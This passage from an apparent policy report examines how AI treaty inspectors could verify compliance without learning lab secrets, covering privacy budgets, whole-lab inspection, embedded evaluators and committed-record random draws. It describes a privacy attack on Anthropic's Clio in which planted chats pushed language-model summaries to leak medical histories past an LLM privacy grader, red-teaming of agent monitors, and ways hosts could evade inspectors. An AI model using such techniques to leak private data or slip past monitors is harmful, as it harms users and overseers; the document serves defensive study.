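They needed to ask about random groups of clients, but a question describing such a group in detail would have had many conditions and a very noisy answer. They used arithmetic to choose the groups instead. A typical question multiplied each client number by a prime, raised the result to a power, and counted the clients for whom a certain digit was divisible by 5. This picked out a nearly random group with very few conditions.

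Cohen and Nissim asked 3,500 such questions about a range of client numbers that contained 73 loans. The noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 4. Using a linear program, they correctly identified the status of all 73 loans. They also made no mistakes on ranges with 110, 130 and 142 loans, after asking 3,500 questions about each.

They used more questions than they needed. In a simulation with 100 records and the same amount of noise, about 1,150 questions were enough for 95% accuracy and 2,050 for 99%. More noise would have given some protection. With 2,550 questions, accuracy fell below 95% once the standard deviation of the noise reached 7.

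Aircloak verified that the attack achieved the best possible result under the contest's rules. It later reported a fix, which Cohen and Nissim had not examined when they wrote. According to *When the signal is in the noise* (2018), the company restricted the SQL functions that made the attack possible. In a later version of the system, *Diffix Elm* (2022), analysts can no longer specify which individuals a count includes.

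Diffix applied its rules to each question separately, and all 3,500 questions passed. A lab that approved an inspector's queries one at a time could make the same mistake, because the danger comes from the queries in combination. Negotiating 3,500 queries individually could take months, which might protect the lab by accident. But if the two sides signed a plan that permitted a class of queries, the inspector could run them all in an afternoon.

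### When a refusal gives the answer away

A system could look at the data and refuse any question whose answer would expose a record, but the refusal may itself expose the record. Shmatikov gives an example in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides. A database contains three secret numbers. The questioner asks for their sum, and the system answers 15. The questioner then asks for the largest, and the system refuses.

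The questioner now knows that all three numbers are 5, because the answer would expose a number only if all three were equal. If the largest had been 10, for example, the answer would not have shown which of the three it was, so the system could have given it safely.

A refusal can also reveal a number when combined with a later answer. Suppose that each of three numbers lies between 0 and 100 and that the system must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

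Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the system decide whether to refuse a question without looking at the secret data. It may use only the earlier questions, its answers to them, and the new question. The questioner has the same information and could predict a refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing new. In the first example, three fives are consistent with a sum of 15, so the system would refuse to give the largest number whatever the real numbers were, even if they were 2, 3 and 10 and an answer would have been harmless.

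Both managed access and jointly signed plans let a host refuse a query after considering its own records. If a lab declines only the queries that touch its best training method, a dishonest inspector can tell from the refusals where to look. The lab could avoid this by having the sealed machine refuse queries under a fixed rule that ignores the records. An honest inspector would also know that a refusal was not made to conceal a violation. But the rule would probably block some useful queries, and the inspector could still learn secrets from the machine's answers.

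### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, limits what all the answers together can reveal about one record. Microsoft's *Database Privacy* describes the idea informally: the system behaves in essentially the same way whether or not any one individual is in the data. Formally, let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one record, and let M be the procedure that produces the answers. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S,

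Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, including the record makes any output at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 5, including it could make an output nearly 150 times as likely.

For a simple count, the system can meet this condition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. The values of ε for successive answers add up, so the two sides can agree on a total, called the privacy budget, and let the inspector decide how to spend it. Suppose each record describes one training run and the total budget is 1:

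| Question | Budget spent | Average error | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many runs had no recorded approval? | 0.5 | 2 runs | 0.5 |
| How many runs have gaps in their logs? | 0.3 | 3.3 runs | 0.2 |
| How many runs did staff relabel afterwards? | 0.2 | 5 runs | 0 |

After the third question, the machine must stop answering questions about these records. The budget also defeats attacks like the one on Diffix. If a budget of 1 were split equally among 3,500 questions, each answer would be off by 3,500 on average, although no true count could exceed 73.

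### Noise that hides one violation

This guarantee suits a census, where nobody needs to know about any particular person. An inspector may need to find one hidden project. Suppose each record describes a whole project. Differential privacy then makes the machine's outputs nearly the same whether or not the forbidden project exists, and that is the difference the inspector wants to detect. If the machine's output is an alarm, the definition gives

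Pr(alarm if there is a violation) ≤ e^ε × Pr(alarm if there is none)

With a total budget of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the inspector would detect the project at most 2.7% of the time. More queries would not help, because they all draw on the same budget. A 90% chance of detection would require a budget of at least 4.5. A dishonest inspector could use that larger budget to find out just as reliably whether the lab had a particular innocent project it wanted to keep secret.

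The lab could define a record as one line of a log. A forbidden project with 1,000 lines would then be easier to detect, because the factor e^ε for one line could rise to e^(1000ε) for the whole project. But this would also expose every innocent project of that size, and a lab's valuable secrets are usually spread over whole projects. Differential privacy is more useful for questions about the lab as a whole, such as how much of its computing power goes to training, or for protecting the staff and customers who appear in its records.

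Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, study AI audits that protect people in this way. They don't claim that anyone uses such audits yet. In their model, an auditor divides a privacy budget among several statistics, such as error rates for different groups of people. The developer sees the division and puts its effort into the problems that the auditor will measure best.

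Their worked example has three kinds of harm that start out equal, but the auditor considers one three times as important as each of the others. If the auditor divides the budget and follow-up work equally, the developer reduces each harm by about 16%. If the auditor concentrates on the important one, the developer reduces that harm by about 31% and the other two by only 5%. Total harm, weighted by importance, is slightly lower when the auditor concentrates (3.97) than when the auditor divides equally (4.19). These figures come from a model, not from the behaviour of real developers.

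An inspector could avoid some of this gaming by hiding how it divides the budget. The host's protection depends on the total, so the two sides could agree on the total in advance, and the inspector could reveal the division only when the queries run.

Hiding the source of a tip similarly makes audits less effective. An organisation that sees which of its activities auditors examine may be able to identify the employee who reported a problem. Auditors can protect the employee by following tips only some of the time and otherwise choosing at random. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, measure each report's protection with a parameter δ, where a smaller value means better protection. They prove that this method can never outperform random auditing by more than δ. If auditors pick one of 100 projects and only one is guilty, a random pick finds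 it 1% of the time, so with δ = 0.05, a tip could raise their chances to 6% at most.

### Filters made of language models

Some systems rely on language models to remove private details and offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, summarises how people use the company's Claude models. It extracts the main features of each chat, groups similar chats, drops small groups and writes a summary of each remaining group. It instructs a language model to leave out identifying details and uses another to grade the summaries for privacy.

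In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system. They mixed invented medical chats with real chats on other subjects, then added chats of their own designed to make the summaries reveal more. They assumed the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. They recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and what they recovered was almost always correct. The model that graded the summaries missed major leaks.

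Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, it presented a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude usage data through the system. It also reported that a third-party audit had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who both had a motive to target someone and could add many chats to the data.

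This attack would be harder in an inspection, because inspectors don't normally write the lab's logs. But an inspector who tested the lab's AI agents would create log entries, and an employee who secretly worked for a rival could create more. The attack is another reason to keep written summaries out of a sealed machine's output.

### Limits on output, questions and timing

An inspector can detect a violation with very little output. One run could perform 1,000 checks and report only whether any had failed. The two sides could therefore cap the number of bits that leave the machine over the whole life of the agreement. B bits can distinguish at most 2^B possibilities, so ten bits would narrow the million training recipes to about 1,000. But a cap doesn't control which secret leaks, and a dishonest inspector could use all the bits to extract the most valuable one. An honest inspector might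 run out of bits just when an alarm made more questions necessary.

Some yes-or-no questions also leak much less than others. The 20 questions about the training recipe were efficient because each answer was equally likely to be yes or no. If an honest lab would answer "no" 99% of the time, as it might when asked whether it had broken a specific rule, each answer carries on average

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

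Twenty such answers carry at most 1.6 bits instead of 20. The machine could test each query on invented records of honest labs and reject it if the answers varied too much. The two sides would first have to agree on what an honest lab's records look like, and a lab with an unusual method might still stand out.

They could also limit inspectors to fixed classes of query, such as total computing time for each cluster, so that an inspector can't choose which records an answer covers. In experiments with prediction systems that use differential privacy, *Auditing Private Prediction* reports significantly lower leakage when attackers could not control the queries. But with a narrow class, the host knows what to prepare for. Fixed totals can also leak information through subtraction. If only one project starts between two monthly reports, and the others carry on as before, the increase in computing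 time reveals the new project's size.

Finally, the machine could release an alarm at once but hold back the details for a year. A year-old training method may be worth little to a rival if AI capabilities change as quickly as Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect. The delay would also prevent an inspector from using one detailed answer to choose the next question. But it would do little to protect secrets that stay useful for longer, such as the design of a lab's security systems. And if other states would not act on an alarm without the details, a host could use the year to finish the forbidden work.

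## Inspectors who may read anything inside an AI lab

A privacy budget or a cap on output limits what an inspector can learn. On 5 August 2026, AI Frontiers published a proposal that removes such limits. Under whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and read almost anything they liked. Nobody would sign queries in advance, and no sealed machine would filter the answers.

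### What inspectors could see and enforce

The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware. They would also have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. AI Frontiers compares this to what a company's head of security can see. Labs already do most of the necessary monitoring of their own staff and systems. People could never read all the data, so inspectors might direct AI agents to search it and pass possible violations to a human. The agents could be the company's own or outside ones that the inspectors trust.

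To restrict automated research, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether those jobs are meant to improve AI capabilities. They could limit how long agents work alone, track how much computing power the lab uses to run AI models internally, and stop AI systems from starting training runs or approving releases. They could also restrict post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. If post-training improved a model too much, they could block its release.

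A fixed script would struggle to check rules about capabilities research, because whether a job counts as capabilities research depends on its purpose. Inspectors who can read everything can compare different kinds of record, and could notice, for example, that a run is logged as a safety evaluation while researchers discuss it in their messages as a new training method. To fool these inspectors, the host has to make the logs, messages, code and employees' answers agree.

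The inspectors' questions may be less secret than they seem. Lab systems usually record who opens which file, so the host could follow an investigation through its access logs. If inspectors used the lab's AI agents, the host would be running the software that receives the questions and writes the answers. Inspectors could avoid both problems by copying the records to their own machines, but that would mean taking everything the lab had written off its premises.

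### Whether research could stay hidden

AI Frontiers compares hiding an unapproved training run to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is plausible for a large run at a declared lab, because such a run occupies thousands of chips and involves many people. The proposal relies on counting chips to find large projects elsewhere. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so auditors could compare those companies' production and sales records with the chips that labs declare, then check satellite images and electricity use.

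Counting chips works much less well for small projects. If auditors could account for 99.9% of ten million chips, the missing 10,000 would fill 1,250 clusters of eight. One such cluster would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations in the study that Scher cites. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge in verifying research restrictions.

But a cheat with a small cluster would eventually want a bigger one, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several important innovations depends on scale. The largest clusters are the easiest to find and monitor. Inspectors could review every training run on them for new methods, which would stop a cheat from using them to exploit what it had learned in secret. Inspectors would still miss a state that also had a large secret data centre.

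Automating AI research makes secret projects easier to hide. A frontier project currently needs people with rare skills. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have these skills, and inspectors can notice when such people disappear from their usual jobs. If AI systems could do the research alone, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

### Whether the secrets are already lost

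AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would learn a rival's secrets but argues that states can steal them anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish their work and share discoveries on company chat. A foreign government could bribe or coerce insiders, hack in, or hide spyware in equipment before delivery. Scher also doubts that company security could keep out a well-resourced state, but notes that stolen secrets may lag behind the frontier.

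Inspectors would be unnecessary if spies could read a lab's records as easily, because the spies would already know whether the lab was breaking the treaty. But a spy needs only one good document, while an inspector needs assurance that there is nothing else to find. An inspector with enough access to get that assurance would see far more than most spies, and sooner.

AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades visiting each other's military bases and counting warheads by hand. But an inspector who reads a lab's work logs may learn how to train a better model, while counting warheads doesn't teach weapon design.

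### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Whole-lab inspection combines several of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue. Of the 28, eight deal with covert projects, 12 with declared organisations, five with the use of declared chips, and three with preventing the spread of dangerous models and methods. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. For declared organisations, full-time auditors rank second, after code review by AI. The precedent for these auditors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

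According to Scher, the code review is difficult because outside inspectors have to confirm that the right review happens whenever it should, and because the AI reviewer has to be skilled, hard to trick and unwilling to sabotage the check. The search agents in whole-lab inspection would need the same qualities, and the company's own agents would be the hardest to trust.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for interviews, since it lets inspectors question a site's staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This could protect the researcher from threats or recruitment attempts, but few people would admit to a secret government project with their own government listening.

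International search warrants would let inspectors search homes, files and computers outside the lab. These searches could find useful evidence, because research is difficult and researchers benefit from writing down their ideas. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant to prevent abuse. The host would then have some influence over who decides, and its officials might still warn the target. Short notice would reduce the risk of a warning, but no state has used the chemical treaty's right to short-notice inspections.

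Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding covert projects. Whistleblowers also reveal little about an honest lab, because they need to report only violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, a total of more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Automation is a weakness here too, because a project with few people has few potential whistleblowers. Scher thinks AI systems may be doing much or even all of the research by the time a treaty takes effect.

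Scher also warns that governments could misuse badly protected mechanisms for political repression or surveillance, a risk that grows with the amount inspectors can read.

### Separating the evidence of compliance from the secrets

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. In August 2026, War on the Rocks used this episode to argue that solving one verification problem in AI can worsen another. Wider access provides more assurance but exposes more secrets. Limits on access leave doubts, which domestic opponents can use to demand more access. Better analysis software helps inspectors detect violations,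 but also infer secrets.

The difficulty is greatest where forbidden and permitted work share the same facilities. A missile silo has one purpose, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is easy to see, like a silo, but may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes at once. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. A government may refuse to reveal this information even if a company's training methods are easy to steal.

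Stored data add a risk that grows with time, because future software could find more in them. An inspector might copy a million messages and learn little from them at first. Two years later, an AI system might piece together a training method from remarks scattered through them, much as attackers rebuilt private records from harmless-looking totals. War on the Rocks notes that even a series of narrow compliance reports may show how often a lab runs experiments, especially when combined with hiring data and electricity use.

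War on the Rocks therefore requires what it calls "filterability". Monitoring should use both technology and institutional rules to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, as a promise to ignore the rest is not enough. The host should also be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether any system for monitoring AI computing could meet this standard against a hostile state.

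In a whole-lab inspection, the host could log the files that inspectors open, but it could not check what they remember or tell their governments. A host that watches every search can also work out what the inspectors suspect and prepare for their next question. One compromise would be to hide the access log from the host for six months. The host could then check the log for signs of spying without being able to follow a current investigation, but it would be too late to take back anything the inspectors had learned.

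### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest existing practice to whole-lab inspection is the work of outside evaluators at AI companies. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI, reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a second tester from Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses. Whole-lab inspection would rely on monitoring systems like these, so inspectors would have to test them before trusting their records.

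In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators and said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". In the negotiations that followed, the companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The two sides discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. These discussions suggest the companies believed they still had secrets to protect.

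On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six people, with company computers and office space. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The clearest terms are Apollo's, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length:

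| | Whole-lab inspection (proposed) | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | From the rival state | Six people, chosen by the host | Six people for four months, chosen by the host |
| Records | Messages, work logs, code and computing records | Roughly what the host's own risk teams see, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
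| Staff | Inspectors may question employees | The host encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; the host must know before substantive talks with others |

Critics said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the kind of question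 a treaty inspector would ask.

METR had already studied automated research at Anthropic under a separate arrangement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it examined data on training, computing and unreleased models and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The true rate could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, so if a treaty had capped it at 1.5 times, even this access would not have settled whether Anthropic complied.

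Access let METR disagree with its host. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also had to judge which records to believe. Employees claimed in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, and METR treated this as very weak evidence. An inspector's search agent might have reported the same messages as proof of a violation.

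The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said the details could give others a roadmap. Redaction can protect Anthropic because the company trusts METR to keep what it reads confidential, but it would not protect a lab from a rival state's inspector, who would learn the secret by reading the original.

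Six people also can't read everything a lab produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of them. AI search agents would let a small team cover more, if the team could trust the agents.

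### How a host could adapt

If a lab knows inspectors may read its messages, its researchers can write fewer of them, keep vaguer notes, and tell fewer colleagues about sensitive work. Managers might not have to order this, since people become careful about what they write when outsiders are reading. Staff may also be wary of talking to the inspectors. thezvi warns of such an effect at OpenAI, which had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration.

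Writing less down slows research, because colleagues can't build on results they never see. It is especially hard in automated research, where AI agents work from written instructions, code and stored results. A lab that wanted to hide such a project would be more likely to move it elsewhere, perhaps to an affiliate or a government site that the inspectors don't know about, than to stop recording it. The declared lab could then give inspectors complete and truthful records of everything that remained.

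Inspectors at the declared lab would have to look for signs of the missing work. Scher suggests comparing a lab's records with its products and testing its models for gains in ability that the permitted research can't explain. A new training method might also appear in the lab's code with no record of failed experiments or earlier drafts. The lab could invent a history for the method, but it would have to add that history to logs that inspectors might already have read.

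## Random draws from records the lab can no longer change

A commitment keeps a lab from quietly rewriting its log, without inspectors having to read the log and learn everything in it. The lab, or a device in its data centre, sends the inspector a short fingerprint of each record soon after the work finishes. Later, the two sides draw some records at random, and computers in a guarded room compare them with the fingerprints and look for violations. The lab can know all the rules in advance, because it learns which records will be checked only when it can no longer change them.

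### The warhead protocol

This approach is modeled on nuclear disarmament. Inspectors who watch a state dismantle its warheads need to know that the warheads are real, but the state can't let them learn the design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed comparing each object with a reference warhead without revealing the design of either. The inspector could pick the reference at random from deployed missiles, where a state is unlikely to keep fakes.

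A machine fires neutrons through each object onto a panel of detectors. The resulting pattern would reveal the warhead's design, so the host secretly preloads the panel with the negative of that pattern. Detectors start with higher counts where the warhead lets fewer neutrons through. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about the same total, so the inspector sees a flat image.

A host with a fake warhead could load one panel to suit the reference and another to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must load both panels before the inspector decides at random which one goes behind which object. If the panels differ, they have a 50% chance of ending up the wrong way round, in which case both images show a pattern. After five rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32. The draw poses no risk to an honest host because its panels are interchangeable.

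The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a small version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), and tested it on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. Matching arrangements gave a flat image, and different ones left a visible pattern. The experiment showed that the physics works on simple objects, but no state has yet used the method on a real warhead.

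### Fixing a record without showing it

An AI lab can fix a digital record with a hash, the kind of fingerprint that identifies the software on a sealed machine. The lab adds a random number r to the record m and sends the inspector the hash of both:

c = H(m, r)

The lab keeps the record, m, and the random number, r. If it later has to show the record, it reveals both, and the inspector recomputes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different record that gives the same hash, c, so the lab can't substitute one. Without r, an inspector who knew that a record could say only "approved" or "not approved" could hash both phrases and see which one matched.

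A commitment proves only that the lab hasn't changed a record since committing to it. If the log was false when the lab committed to it, the hash will still match. Several researchers therefore want to collect evidence directly from the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites Shavit (2023) for the idea of rerunning part of a lab's declared work. In Shavit's scheme, AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training, and the lab must show that its declared training run would have produced those snapshots.

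Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, develops the idea in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a system that nobody has yet built. The system would group a few hundred AI chips into a pod that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. A network tap on each cable would copy the traffic, hash it in small pieces and send the hashes to the inspector. If AI agents in the pod were doing research, their instructions and answers would pass through the tap too.

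The inspector supplies the tap, so the lab needs to be sure that the tap doesn't leak the traffic. A simple glass splitter gives the lab a copy of everything the tap sends. The lab hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the results match the tap's hashes. It then resends the hashes as a fresh signal from its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the brightness or timing of the light. Another splitter lets the inspector's device confirm that the lab forwarded the right hashes. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry stolen data.

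The lab keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it. It also writes a manifest listing what each group of hashes represents, such as the answer to a prompt or a file download. The manifest may be false, but the inspector can check any entry by having the lab produce the corresponding traffic.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system in which the commitments can come from network hardware or from the trusted execution environments already built into some AI chips. A lab could use both. If an attempt to cheat had a 20% chance of defeating one system and a 5% chance of defeating the other, it would have a 1% chance of defeating both, provided they shared no weakness.

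Harack and colleagues also see commitments as a way to introduce inspections gradually. A nervous state could commit to its records now and open them only after a long delay, which the parties could shorten as trust grew. But Harack and colleagues warn that a commitment nobody opens may conceal a lie, so the lab must be required to open some commitments, chosen at random or by the other side.

### A draw that neither side controls

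The lab would choose harmless records to open if the choice were its own, while an inspector could use the manifest to find the records most likely to contain secrets. Cankaya leaves the choice to the inspector, although the design assumes random samples. A joint draw would protect the lab better. Cryptographers have known how to make one since the early 1980s, when Manuel Blum showed how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin by telephone.

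Suppose the records are numbered from 0 to 99,999. The two sides draw one as follows:

1. Each side secretly picks a number in that range and sends the other a commitment to it.
2. When both commitments have arrived, each side reveals its number and checks the other's against the commitment.
3. They add the two numbers and subtract 100,000 if the total is 100,000 or more.

If the lab picked 61,204 and the inspector picked 73,950, the total is 135,154, so they drop the leading 1 and open record 35,154. Neither side could adjust its number to suit the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one side picked at random. To draw 1,000 records, they can pick much longer numbers and put the total into a public formula that generates the list.

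The side that reveals its number last has an advantage, because it can work out the result beforehand. If a lab revealed last and saw that the draw would include its forbidden work, it could claim that its computer had crashed. If the rules then allowed a fresh draw, the lab could repeat the excuse until a draw missed that work. With a 13% chance of a miss each time, this would take seven or eight draws on average.

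The rules therefore have to make refusal unattractive. In Cankaya's design, a lab that can't produce a record to match its hash fails the check outright, and a treaty could treat a missing number the same way. For example, if the lab didn't reveal its number within an hour, the inspector could choose all 1,000 records freely. If the inspector didn't reveal its number, it would lose that month's inspection. To allow for accidents, each side could leave a sealed copy of its number with a neutral party.

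The two sides could instead use a public random number that appears after the deadline for commitments, as the open computing network described at the start does. This is simpler, but both sides must trust the source. For a related problem, in which two states each need to test the same device, Harack and colleagues suggest using radioactive decay to randomise the order of the tests, so that neither state could count on being the last to handle the device.

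### Replaying the drawn records in a guarded room

Someone still has to examine the drawn records without taking their contents away. Cankaya would do this in a small guarded room inside the lab's own data centre, so that confidential data stay in the building. Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and that deletes the data afterwards. Sharing a neutral centre would mean fewer rooms to guard, but the lab would have to send its most sensitive files there.

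In Cankaya's version, the inspector sends the list of drawn hashes into the room over a link that carries data in only one direction. The lab supplies the matching traffic and whatever else the computers need to repeat the work, such as the model. The room contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the lab, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each system goes through the same steps:

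1. It hashes the lab's files and compares the results with the commitments.
2. It repeats the computation and checks that the output matches the recorded one.
3. It looks for violations, for example with an AI model that reads the output.
4. It compares its verdict with those of the other systems.

Nothing leaves the room unless the systems agree. If they find no problem, the room releases only the hashes it has checked. If they find one, it can release the hashes of the suspicious records.

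Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips round their results at every step, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The lab therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya reports reproducing the rounding exactly for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using a proof-of-concept program that was not built for speed.

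The inspector may also need to use fast AI chips that it doesn't trust. Cankaya proposes giving those chips the inputs but not the answer the lab recorded. A small computer that the inspector does trust then compares the chips' answer with the lab's. A sabotaged chip couldn't simply copy the recorded answer, because it wouldn't have access to it.

A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because it could come from a hardware fault, a mistake in the lab's notes or a bug in the checking software. Cankaya leaves the investigation procedure open but insists that the two sides agree on one beforehand. Otherwise a guilty lab could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or an inspector could treat every malfunction as a violation. The inspector's system could also leak one bit of information through a deliberate failure, so the agreement would need to limit the number of faults allowed.

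### How many records to draw

Suppose a lab has committed to 100,000 records, of which 200 show banned work, and the two sides draw 1,000. The formula for choosing rooms under the chemical weapons treaty applies here too. With N records in total, K of them banned and n drawn, it comes close to

1 − (1 − n/N)^K

If 200 records show banned work and each has a 1% chance of selection, the chance that the draw misses all of them is about 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so it includes at least one about 87% of the time. If only 20 records show banned work, the chance of including at least one falls to about 18%.

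Drawing a banned record helps only if the inspector's software can recognise the violation:

| Banned records | Software always recognises them | Recognises half | Never recognises them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 63% | 0% |
| 20 | 18% | 10% | 0% |

The middle column assumes that the software's mistakes are independent. If the lab has given every banned record the same convincing cover story, the software may miss all of them, and drawing more records won't help.

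Repeating the draw helps detect a small, long-running project. If the lab produces 20 banned records among 100,000 new ones every month, twelve monthly draws have about a 91% chance of including at least one. Whether that deters the lab depends on the penalty, as it did for drivers deciding whether to speed.

False alarms also add up. If the software flags one innocent record in 1,000, each draw of 1,000 records will produce one false alarm on average, and about 63% of draws will produce at least one. A second, more careful check inside the room could remove most of these before anything reached the inspector.

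The lab could try to lower the odds by adding trivial records to the log. If it added 900,000, the same draw of 1,000 would include at least one of the 200 banned records only 18% of the time. It could also put a whole banned project into one record. Harack and colleagues suggest that treaties could limit how many declarations a state submits and how complex they are. Drawing hours of chip time instead of records would solve the problem more directly, since a project that uses 0.2% of the computing time would have the same chance of selection however the lab divided its log.

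The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the size of the lab. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 clean checks give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the work breaks the rules, whether the lab handles a million requests or a billion. But a small share of a large lab's work can still be a lot. In one of Cankaya's examples, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day. About 11,000 clean checks would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, but that could still mean nearly 5 million violations a day. This may be good enough for a rule against large training runs but not for one against a few valuable experiments.

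### Drawing questions as well as records

In the setup described so far, the lab knows what the inspector's software looks for but not which records it will read. The two sides could also make the questions unpredictable. Harack and colleagues recommend that states build the verification system in the open, so that everyone can look for flaws, but keep at least some of the tests secret.

They also see a way to reassure a host that wants to read a test before it runs. The host can commit to its material first and read the test afterwards, when it can no longer prepare. If it has hidden something, it must either take the test and risk exposure or refuse a test that looks harmless to everyone else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or that a treaty could make refusal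 itself a violation.

A treaty could combine these ideas into a monthly procedure:

1. The two sides agree on a class of queries, such as yes-or-no questions about whether an AI agent started or changed a training run without human approval.
2. The inspector writes 200 queries in this class and sends the lab a separate commitment to each one. A neutral reviewer confirms that all 200 belong to the class.
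3. The lab commits to its records for the month.
4. A joint draw picks 20 of the queries and the records that each will search.
5. The guarded room runs the queries and releases a single answer, whether any of them found a violation.
6. After an agreed delay, the inspector reveals the 20 queries, and the lab checks them against the commitments.

If a forbidden project would show up in 30 of the 200 queries, a random draw of 20 includes at least one of those 30 about 97% of the time. The inspector commits to the whole list before the lab fixes its records, so it can't choose a question to suit a secret it has just heard about. It could still fill the list with spying questions, but the reviewer would have to approve them, and the lab would eventually see a tenth of them.

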